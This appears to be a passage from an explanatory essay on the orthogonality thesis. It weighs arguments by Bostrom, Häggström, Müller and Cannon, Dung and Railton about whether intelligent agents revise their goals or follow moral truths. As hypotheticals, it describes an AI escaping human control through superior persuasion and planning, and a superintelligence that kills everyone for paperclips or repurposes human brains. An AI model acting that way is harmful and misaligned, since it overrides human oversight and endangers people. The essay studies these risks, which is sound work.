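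This explains some cases, and Bostrom agrees that people often don't know precisely what their final goals are. But he thinks people sometimes change the goals themselves as well as their beliefs about them. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. This person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which brings a change of goals. Either way, an existing goal leads to the new one.

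Dung offers two other replies. The first is that only basic biological drives are people's final goals. Nobody decides on reflection to stop wanting to breathe or eat, so people's final goals would be as stable as the paperclip maker's. But it is hard to believe that everything else people value, including their children, is only a means to things like air and food, and hunger strikers put a cause above a basic drive. The second is that humans and AI systems are very different. Training may fix an AI's final goals independently of its reasoning, even if this isn't true of humans.

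Hume's calm passions suggest another explanation. The banker may have wanted money but also wanted to be useful and to think well of himself, and on reflection these calmer desires outweighed his desire for money. Müller and Cannon themselves say that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. An agent that wants only paperclips has no other desire that could lead it to criticise that goal.

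If this is right, it matters whether advanced AI systems would have a single goal or many loosely connected ones. An AI with many goals might revise some of them, as the banker did. But it would judge them by its other goals, which needn't include anything humans consider moral.

### "Not its goal after all"

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental measure of value, and then switch to it. Häggström replied that such an AI would never have had the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and then to pursue that instead.

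We could say the same about anyone, for example that the banker's final goal was always to get rich until something worthier turned up. If every change of goal shows that the agent had a different goal all along, no observation could count against the claim that intelligent agents don't revise their final goals in this way. Häggström admits that his answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending.

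To avoid the circle, we could identify an agent's goal before it reflects. We might use the goal its programmers wrote into its code, or the one that best predicts its choices so far. If the agent then dropped that goal, and no threat, bribe or other benefit made dropping it a way to further the goal, we would have to accept that it had revised the goal. For many systems, however, it would be hard to establish the original goal.

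The circularity weakens the orthogonality thesis less than it weakens the claim that intelligent agents in general keep their goals. The thesis requires only that a highly intelligent agent could judge every change by the number of paperclips that result. To show that such an agent is impossible, a critic would have to explain why judging changes this way makes an agent worse at predicting or planning. Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligent agent would be able to reflect on its goals, which their opponents can accept. They don't show that an agent that keeps a strange goal after reflection must be less capable.

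An AI also may not need to be good at ethics to escape human control. Dung finds it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it surpassed humans in some strategically important domains. For example, it might be much better at engineering, persuasion and planning. The risk would then not depend on whether the AI met Bostrom's definition, and so would not depend on the ambiguity that Müller and Cannon found.

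### If there are moral truths

Something other than its present goal may still motivate an agent. Müller and Cannon suspect that their opponents have to assume relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. If so, they argue, people who warn of human extinction can only mean that it would be bad by their own ethics, and can't discuss the matter with someone who disagrees. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that there are objective moral truths, but says that he discusses ethics almost every day. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require relativism, because an agent could know that its goal was objectively bad and pursue it anyway.

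Müller and Cannon accept that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, but ask whether an AI without any motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous. That is a different question, because a paperclip maker that doesn't care about morality still has a strong motive to make paperclips.

Häggström thinks that three claims would together undermine most of his reasoning:

- There are objective moral truths (*moral realism*).
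- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of *moral internalism*).

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't think anyone can rule it out. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

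He also argues that internalism doesn't have the consequence people hope for. In the version he considers, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. The standard objection is that amoralists seem possible. For example, a professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give good advice without ever feeling motivated to do what she says is right. Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist but deny that her statements express genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses words like "ought" to report what other people call right.

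A superintelligent AI could be like this professor. It might say that killing is wrong, explain why better than any human could, and then kill everyone to make paperclips. An internalist would conclude that the AI had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the AI would be just as dangerous. Many internalists hold weaker views, such as that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override moral ones.

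A critic could object that an AI that can't make genuine moral judgements lacks an ability that humans have, so it isn't fully superintelligent. On some internalist accounts the professor does lack a concept that other people have. But even if we stop calling the AI superintelligent, it will be no worse at predicting what people will do or at building factories.

Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong and a belief alone can motivate an agent:

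- The agent may have other desires strong enough to override the belief, like Kant's wicked person, who feels the moral law but puts self-love first.
- High intelligence may not bring any beliefs of this kind. An agent could be excellent at planning while lacking some other faculty that it would need to fully understand moral facts.
- It may be possible to build a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires, but which still pursues whatever final goal its designers choose.

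The first possibility is familiar from human life. The third is harder to assess because it assumes that someone could build a highly intelligent system of this kind and give it any goal.

### Learning facts and values together

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that moral learning and other learning might depend on each other. As Dung describes his argument, an agent may use much the same abilities to learn to respond to evidence and to morally important features of a situation. If so, removing an AI's moral sensitivity could seriously impair its ability to solve other problems. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. He doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his argument is technically compatible with the orthogonality thesis. But it suggests that intelligent systems would tend to acquire moral abilities as they learned.

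Dung replies that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. The orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligent agent to be the best in the world at answering moral questions, since it only implies that the agent might not care about the answers. This reply works if "responding" to morally important features means noticing them and reasoning about them. If it means being motivated by them, Railton's suggestion is a more serious objection, because learning to solve problems would then tend to give an agent certain goals.

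Both sides of this dispute mention psychopaths. Railton notes their difficulties in other areas of thinking, while Dung suggests they may be real examples of amoralists, who understand morality but don't care about it. Each could be right about some psychopaths. But evidence from human brains may not apply to machines that learn differently. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether systems that learn to solve a wide range of problems also become reluctant to harm people when nothing in their training rewards this.

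### Would a moral superintelligence be safe?

Even if every sufficiently intelligent agent acted morally, humans might not survive. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about what would follow if morality required maximizing pleasure. A superintelligent agent would then have strong moral reasons to turn matter into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the agent would use their matter for something else. Bostrom suggests a compromise for people who can still choose an AI's goal, in which they keep the Milky Way and devote the other galaxies to pleasure.

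Häggström thinks uncertainty about the three claims should lower our estimate of the risk but not reduce it to zero. Suppose someone gives the claims a 20% chance of all being true, expects AI to be safe if they are, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if any is false. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 10% = 8%. Häggström acknowledges that it is unclear how to assign probabilities to claims about the nature of morality.

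There are also possibilities between complete freedom of goals and a single moral truth that every intelligent agent follows. Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing an agent's goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could settle almost anywhere. If all three claims about morality are true, it always settles in the same place. But it could also have a limited number of places to settle. Developers would then have to find out which of these goals are acceptable and start an AI with a goal that leads to one of them.
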